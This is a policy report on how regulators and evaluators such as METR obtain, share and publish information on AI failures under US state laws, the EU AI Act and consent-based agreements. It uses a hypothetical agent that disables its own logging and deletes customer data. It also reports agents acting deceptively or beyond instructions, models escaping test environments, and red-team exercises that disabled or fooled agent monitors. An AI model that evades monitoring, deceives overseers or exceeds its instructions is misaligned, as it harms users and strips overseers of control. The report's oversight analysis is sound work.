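# Can regulators learn from AI failures when disclosure needs company consent?

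## What a regulator may obtain, share and publish

AI oversight is the work of people outside an AI company who check how it builds, tests and uses its systems. They work for regulators, government institutes that test models, and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit. This report calls all of these organizations "oversight bodies". They focus mainly on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. Almost everything an oversight body wants to know about a failure starts out inside one of those companies, so oversight depends heavily on the rules about who may learn it and whom they may tell. Some of those rules come from statutes and others from contracts with the companies.

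In a hypothetical case, developer A discovers in January that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) has learned to switch off the software that records its actions. An engineer spots the gap in the logs by luck. The agent has done no damage, and A fixes the fault within a week. In July, an agent at developer B does the same thing. Nobody at B notices for a month, and by then the agent has deleted customers' data.

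To connect these events, an overseer would first have to hear about both. That is doubtful, because A had only a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If A and B reported to different authorities, one authority would have to share its report with the other. Someone would then have to recognise that two differently worded accounts described the same fault. All of this could happen in August, too late to prevent B's accident. To prevent it, an authority that knew about A's fault in February would have had to be free to tell B, or to tell everyone.

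### Three permissions

The regulator in this case needs separate permissions to obtain information from a company, to share it with another authority or company, and to publish it. Different parties can withhold each permission, though discussions of "transparency" tend to treat the three as one.

| Who can refuse | Obtaining | Sharing | Publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Yes, unless a law compels it | Yes, if a contract gives it the choice | Yes, if a contract lets it veto or redact |
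| The authority that receives the information | It can decline to ask | Yes, where the law leaves it the choice | Yes, where the law leaves it the choice |
| The authority that supplied the information | It can decline to supply | Yes, under a rule of originator consent | Yes, under a rule of originator consent |
| The legislature | It can withhold the power to demand | It can forbid sharing by statute | It can forbid publication by statute |

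*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for grading governance arrangements. Separate criteria cover whether an official channel for AI incident reports exists, whether the law obliges anyone to use it, whether near misses count, and whether formal arrangements exist for passing reports between institutions or notifying the public. A country could meet the first three criteria and fail the last. The last criterion also combines sharing reports between institutions with notifying the public, though an authority may be free to brief a sister agency and forbidden to disclose anything publicly.

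A company can refuse a request for information when no law requires it to comply. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Access granted by agreement can also end. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A legislature can remove a company's power to refuse by making disclosure compulsory, as the EU and several US states have done for some incidents.

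Under an originator consent rule, an authority that receives information from another authority may pass it on only if the authority that supplied it agrees. Suppose a British institute sends A's January report to an American regulator under such a rule. The American regulator then needs the institute's agreement before it can warn B, even if A has consented.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 show how much a company's choices can affect what is published. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research.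 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred, and describe in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers at other developers therefore learned what METR had concluded, but got much less help in checking whether the same evidence existed at their own companies.

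Compulsory access does not solve this if the regulator cannot share what it learns. Suppose A and B both answer to one regulator, which has full legal power to demand documents, question staff and inspect systems, but the legislature has forbidden it to disclose anything it collects. In January it knows all there is to know about A's fault and can order A to repair it. But it cannot tell B what happened, or warn a developer abroad, a hospital that runs agents built on B's model, or the public. Its one way round the ban is to use its power over B to send examiners, who can ask how B's staff would notice a gap in the logs without explaining why. That may well be enough to prevent the July accident, but it depends on the regulator having spare examiners and thinking to send them, and it does not help anyone outside the regulator's authority.

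### Consent and confidentiality

In consent-gated disclosure, an outsider may receive or pass on information only if the company it concerns agrees. In confidentiality-bound reporting, which is usually compulsory, the law limits what the recipient may pass on or publish.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could include companies' non-public information only with their consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information could appear, and METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise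 any non-public information about themselves. Until a company had approved some of that information for inclusion, it could also withdraw without the public being told, a right known as silent exit.

Bank examination is the standard example of reporting under confidentiality. A US bank must open its records to its examiners. What they learn becomes confidential supervisory information (CSI), and the regulator controls its disclosure.

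The remedy depends on what prevents disclosure. When only the company's consent is needed, the company could release everything, so an outsider has to try to change its incentives or its contract. When the law binds the recipient, the company's willingness to disclose may make no difference, and the restriction has to be loosened by the legislature or by the authority, using whatever discretion the legislature has left it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, suggested a way to loosen such restrictions. Companies' reports to government could stay confidential to protect proprietary information, but agencies might have authority to share anonymised findings with other developers that could benefit from them. In the invented case, such a rule would let the regulator send B a note in February describing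 A's fault without naming A.

### One company or several, incidents or tests

An oversight body can know a lot about one company without knowing much about the industry. In the October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, three people studied a single company's internal document and judged its reasoning. Learning across companies also requires comparing them. Bank examiners usually do this through a horizontal review, in which they put the same questions to several companies at the same time and compare the answers. METR's four-company pilot could have become such a review, but METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies", partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

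Comparison is useful because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, models from different developers may share the same vulnerability. They cite research in which a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) written for one language model also worked on many others. They conclude that somebody needs to set up channels for reporting such findings to every affected party, not only the developer whose model the researchers tested.

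One easy way to find faults that companies share is to have the same people look inside more than one company, but the companies have reasons to prevent this. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), AI companies worried that embedded evaluators, outside staff with access like an employee's, could carry proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible enough guard against leaks, but it would also stop an evaluator still embedded at one lab from looking for the same fault at another.

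The kind of information also matters. An incident report is a company's account to an authority of a harmful or dangerous event involving its AI system. An evaluation finding is a result from testing a model or examining a company's safeguards, whether or not any harm occurred. The same behaviour can fall into either category, depending on where it appears. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI misalignment incidents, quotes the part of California's statutory incident definition that deals with deceptive models. That part covers deceptive behaviour only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only where it materially increases catastrophic risk. On the study's tentative reading, nearly every incident it examined falls outside the statute.

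So if A's staff had provoked their agent into deceiving them in a planned test, that part of the law would not have required them to report the result, because it would have been an evaluation finding. Evaluation findings are more useful for prevention than incident reports because they can arrive before anyone gets hurt, though a test may not resemble real use. Outsiders usually need the company's consent to see them. Usage of "incident" is not settled either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines incident reporting to include near misses and security breaches, and notes that formal reporting duties still vary across jurisdictions.

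### The bank examiner as a model

Bank supervision is the continuing examination of banks by government staff. Examiners read a bank's books and internal risk assessments, interview its employees, and have discretion to demand changes even if the bank has broken no specific rule. Some work on the premises of the largest US banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that they can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, change its management or, in extreme cases, close, according to *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). US limits on this discretion have tightened. In October 2026 the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a federal bank regulator, defended a new rule that narrows what regulators may criticise or take action against,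 according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. He said the rule was meant to focus oversight, not weaken it.

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for applying this model to AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. He thinks this suits industries where the regulator knows less than the companies and the technology changes quickly, because fixed rules would soon go out of date and many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Supervisors can watch, build expertise and wait until they see a reason to intervene. They can also learn about systems that a company uses internally and has never announced.

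In Wills's scheme, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would file regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more, sit in on internal meetings, and eventually delay releases, require modifications or revoke licences. He acknowledges that supervisors may grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than government, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they hold would attract hackers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion. He argues that frontier AI meets both conditions.

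The first benefit Wills expects is that supervisors could spread good safety practice from one developer to another, much like the February warning to B. But neither of his two elements, gathering information and acting on it, provides for this. Both concern the regulator's dealings with a single company, so a supervisor can have both and still lack permission to share.

AI companies have also drawn a weaker form of the banking comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give embedded evaluators continuing access, and wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry". The following month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Hill objects that these evaluators can only investigate and report, whereas a bank examiner has the power to compel.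 The objection seems right, although evaluators may have an advantage in publishing, since METR releases the kind of findings about named companies that bank regulators generally keep confidential. Hill also notes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major bank collapses.

### Where the comparison is weak

Companies are much harder to keep anonymous in frontier AI than in banking. The United States has several thousand banks, so a regulator can describe a failure at "a mid-sized lender" without revealing much about which one it was. METR's pilot had only four participants. If its report mentions "one company", the public has four candidates, and each uninvolved participant can rule itself out and has three. A single detail about the company's tools or products could then identify it. The largest banks are about as recognisable as AI developers, but de-identification, the removal of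 details that would show which company a report concerns, will generally require an AI regulator to remove more of the substance than a bank regulator would.

Some of that information is dangerous in itself, because a precise account of how an agent disabled its monitoring might teach others how to cause the same failure. Leaked news of a bank's weakness may make depositors panic, but it doesn't carry that risk. Anthropic gives this danger, along with commercial sensitivity, as a reason for not making all its safety information public. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general descriptions of risks freely but give details of specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. That seems workable for security flaws with a known remedy. It is harder to apply where no one has a fix, and harder still where the sensitive detail is commercial. An unnamed person who knew of past dealings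 with the labs told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Banks also report standard measures of capital, liquidity and loan losses, but AI companies have no comparable standard for reporting failures. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that existing public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and use different definitions, and that the field lacks standard reporting formats. A's engineers might well file the January event under logging faults while B's lawyers file theirs under loss of customer data, and a search for either term would miss the other report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports under trivial ones. Reports under such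 a rule would be easier to compare, but a list of harms would probably leave out A's near miss, the report that could have helped B.

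## What AI incident laws require companies to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require AI developers to report certain incidents. But developer A probably would not have had to report its January near miss under any of the four laws, and developer B might not have had to tell any US state about the data its agent deleted in July. This is mostly because of how the laws define an incident.

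### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that such a company must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
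2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

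Because of the injury requirement, the clause on model weights would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if nobody got hurt. The catastrophic-risk clause seems to require harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Only the deception clause can apply when there has been no harm.

A's agent certainly subverted monitoring, but it is arguable whether it deceived anyone. A would also have to accept that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers could easily conclude that a logging fault fixed within a week did not show this. B's accident did real damage, but only to data. Nobody was injured and the loss was almost certainly below $1 billion, so B too would have to report only if its agent's behaviour met the deception test.

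The legislature had considered a broader law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. Legislators limited some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Minor failures can also fall outside the definition, so five developers could each have the same fault without any of them having to report it. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

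The duty also depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a very capable model below that threshold would fall outside the duty however it behaved. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model.

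A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police. The 15-day rule applies "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but the statute is unclear on whether a company that has called the police must also file with the Office of Emergency Services. On one reading, the office could miss the most urgent cases.

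The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. This is a serious omission for anyone trying to connect failures at two companies, because a shared cause is more likely to show up in logs and a proper investigation than in a paragraph written within two weeks.

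California can learn about failures in other ways. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A's near miss might appear in one of these summaries if A thought it relevant. Members of the public can also file incident reports. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have legal protection if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger. The engineer who noticed the gap in A's logs might qualify for this protection, depending on their job.

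After receiving a report, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Foreign governments and other developers are not on the list of recipients. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own, which would leave out the offices that receive similar reports in New York and Illinois.

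Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. Such an exemption normally allows an agency to refuse a request, but doesn't by itself forbid the agency from disclosing the information. The office could perhaps warn B about a type of fault in general terms, without sending it A's report. But SB 53 doesn't expressly authorise such warnings, and a cautious official would probably treat the list of permitted recipients as complete.

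The only regular disclosure is an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, starting on 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If A had reported its fault in January, the fault would normally have appeared in the following January's report, about six months after B's accident, and perhaps only as part of a count of incidents.

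California could also stop receiving incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead, provided it is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require them to send reports to California. The federal bills that might create such a rule are still pending.

### California's next steps

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of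 AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

The announcement also proposes to "expand safety incident reporting" but does not specify which events or companies it would add. Lower reporting thresholds would help most with A's near miss. Longer reports would make it easier to match A's fault with B's, but only if both companies had to file. Neither change would let the state warn B unless legislators also changed who may receive a report. All of these changes would need new legislation because the current definition of an incident is in the statute.

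The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents to justify the recommendations. In these incidents, models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An escape that caused no injury or catastrophic damage would count under SB 53 only if it met the deception test. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action during ten evaluation runs. Even if those cases met the definition, the institute would not have to report them to California, because SB 53 puts that duty on developers.

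If California expands reporting, it will have more reports to sort. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they know and government checking it. They also think California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two of the report's writers have since joined organisations with a direct interest in how California handles incident reporting, one the Office of Emergency Services and the other Anthropic.

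SB 53 requires the office to review every report from a developer and allows it to review reports from the public, but the statute sets no order of priority and does not require anyone to compare new reports with old ones. Sorting by harm alone would put A's report near the bottom. An office that also sorted by mechanism, with a category for agents that disable their own monitoring, could easily find A's report when B's arrived. Sorting by both is probably worthwhile, since frontier developers are likely to file few reports for now.

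### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says this version moved closer to California's law but kept some marked differences, including a shorter deadline.

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, so A and B would have the same grounds for not reporting. But a company that does have to report has only 72 hours, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. The separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger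 matches California's.

Developers send their reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state regulator of banks and insurers. The office answers to the superintendent of financial services. The department already examines banks, but the AI reporting provisions do not authorize the new office to inspect a company's systems or question its staff. They require it to review the reports that developers send.

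New York's sharing rule is looser than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), New York's office may share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with "other governmental entities". Read literally, that phrase covers California's Office of Emergency Services, federal agencies and arguably a foreign government institute. The office may consider trade secrets and security before sharing, while California's officials are required to consider them.

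Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, and remain so after the office passes them on. But New York cannot exempt them from another state's records law. California's specific exemption covers incident reports submitted under SB 53, which may not include one forwarded from New York. Another exemption might apply, but New York officials may want that settled before they send anything sensitive.

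Other developers are not governmental entities, so B still could not receive A's report under this rule. The annual report, which starts in January 2028, must include anonymised and aggregated information about incidents and any other information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, subject to the usual exclusions for trade secrets and security. The office could use the report to describe a recurring fault, though a yearly publication would be a slow way to warn anyone.

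The office can also improve the system without new legislation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. It could, for instance, require a follow-up report on causes. Like California, New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but developers who use this option must send the office a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities.

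The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but they don't face these fines if they fail to.

### Illinois

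Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Its definition of an incident again matches California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies.

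Illinois's sharing terms follow California's. Either recipient may send reports to the state legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the same four risks. Reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The first annual summary is due by January 2029, two years after California's. Illinois may also accept an equivalent federal regime in place of its own, only if that regime requires independent audits.

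*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

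The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work.

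State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If either office asks for access to the report, the Act again entitles it to a redacted version. The developer may redact only what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Still, the developer first decides what the regulator reads. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one another way.

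The audit also covers only the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would check whether the company follows its own published procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, and could find an unreported incident that way. But the Act does not require the auditor to search the company's records for incidents it should have reported.

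### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 covers companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. One accident could trigger both duties if a high-risk system runs on another company's systemic-risk model.

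Both duties concern "serious incidents", which Article 3 defines more broadly than the American laws define critical incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. There is no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. B's deletion of customers' data could well qualify as harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the data was personal. A's near miss would not qualify because it led to none of these outcomes.

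Under Article 55 the model's provider must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act leaves the exact deadlines to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance. Signatories must make a first report within two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which declined to sign the code in 2025.

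The Code improves on the state laws in two ways that matter for comparing companies. It counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report a theft that California's clause on weights does not cover unless someone is hurt. It also calls for an analysis of root causes and any connected patterns the company has noticed, including data on near misses. Of the four regimes, the Code comes closest to collecting near misses, but a company supplies this data only when it has a serious incident to report, and A had none.

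Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. Where certain other EU laws already require equivalent reports, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

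Article 73 also fills some of the forensic gap that LaRoche found in the American laws. The provider must investigate the incident and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have taken action. If the same product failed in Spain and then in Poland, the Commission should hear of both failures. The American laws make passing reports on almost entirely optional.

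The AI Office can also request information on its own initiative. Article 91 lets the Commission require a general-purpose model's provider to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly, with access through an interface or to the source code. Companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. After a report from B, the AI Office could in principle carry out a horizontal review by asking every other provider how it would notice an agent that had switched off its logs. None of the three states' reporting provisions contains a comparable power.

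Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, the integrity of investigations, and public and national security. They may ask only for data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion requirement might hamper an authority looking for patterns over several years, depending on how broadly it interprets that need.

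Under Article 78, these limits do not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could therefore probably warn B about a type of fault if the warning did not reveal A's trade secrets, although neither reporting article requires it to. Article 78 also contains a weaker version of originator consent. In some cases involving police, border or asylum authorities, an authority must consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, but does not need its agreement.

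Sharing outside the EU is harder, because the Commission and member states may give confidential information to a foreign regulator only if they have an arrangement with it that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American state without such an arrangement could not get B's report from the AI Office. The public might not learn much either, because neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires an annual summary of incidents.

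Most other countries have less incident information to share. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Incident reports there generally go through channels that governments built for other purposes, and the duty to report tends to fall on the businesses that use a model. Businesses might therefore report the same fault to a bank regulator in one country and a privacy regulator in another.

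The duties in the table below apply whether or not a company consents, although Illinois lets developers redact their audits. What other authorities and developers can learn depends on the reporting thresholds and secrecy rules.

| Duty | Company consent needed? | What can go unreported or unseen | Other authorities that may learn of it | What other companies and the public may learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
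| California incident reports | No | Most events without injury or catastrophic damage | Federal government and state agencies, if officials choose | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York incident reports | No | Same as California | Any governmental entity, if the office chooses | Anonymised annual report from 2028, with other safety information |
| Illinois incident reports | No | Same as California | Federal government and state agencies, if officials choose | Anonymised annual report by 2029 |
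| Illinois audits | No, but the company makes redactions | Whatever the company lawfully redacts | Emergency agency and Attorney General, in redacted form | Summary and redacted report |
| EU general-purpose models | No | Near misses unconnected to a serious incident | National authorities where appropriate; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Warnings, if authorities choose; no required summary |
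| EU high-risk systems | No | Near misses | The Commission, automatically; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Warnings, if authorities choose; no required summary |

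## Evaluations carried out under agreements with AI companies

An outside evaluator at developer A could have learned of the January near miss even though no law required A to report it. Evaluators usually have no legal right to enter a company, so they negotiate an agreement. The company gives them access to some of its models, records and offices, and in return they protect its secrets and accept limits on what they publish.

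Any term of the agreement could keep A's fault hidden. If the scope covers only models that A is about to release, the evaluator never examines an agent that A uses internally. If the agreement gives access only to the model, the evaluator can't compare what the agent did with what the logs recorded. An evaluator who does find this discrepancy may have to cut the details, delay the report, or ask A's permission to publish anything.

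Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the finished version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then, A's agent might have been working inside the company for months. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. However, OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

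### METR's four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard one would be to shut down.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also told METR what the models could do and how fast progress was going. After each company had seen its private report and approved what METR could disclose, METR combined the approved material with public sources and its own tests in the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

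The report came out in May, about two months after the assessment window closed. That is slow for a warning, but if A had agreed, B could still have read about A's January fault before July, much sooner than in any of the annual summaries that state laws require. Under the pilot's terms, A could have told METR everything and then removed the fault from the public report, or allowed it to appear only without A's name.

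A company could also have withdrawn without being named, which METR calls a silent exit, so the list of four names does not rule out a fifth company that started and withdrew. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced its decision to offer this option. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving out claims that can't be defended is ordinary editorial care, but readers can't tell how much was left out for that reason and how much to avoid offending the companies.

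The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR certifies that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and calls this a subjective judgment. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that the text does not note these removals.

This leaves a gap for a regulator looking for shared faults, because readers can learn from the statement whether the missing text would have changed METR's conclusions, but not whether another developer would have recognised its own problem in that text. METR had already concluded that agents could get round some monitoring, so A's fault might have been just another example of that. A could then have removed it without making the statement inaccurate.

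METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so it published mostly industry-wide conclusions, though its own staff could presumably see which weaknesses recurred. Those conclusions were still substantial. METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

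The evidence included a chart of incidents, which METR rated by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to hide this. The incidents came from companies' public documents, METR's own tests, and companies' private reports to METR. Because the chart is organised by behaviour, it can include near misses, such as an agent that switches off its logs but does no damage, whereas the incident laws mostly define incidents by the damage done.

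METR has also tested monitoring directly at two of the companies. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, though the *Progress Report* adds that Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities. METR did not present the two exercises, which were seven months apart, as a comparison, but they are probably the closest thing so far to a horizontal review for a fault like A's.

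### Risk reports with a private version

Anthropic writes reports on the risks from its own models and publishes them with some passages removed. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to the fuller text, and its reviews give some idea of what the public misses.

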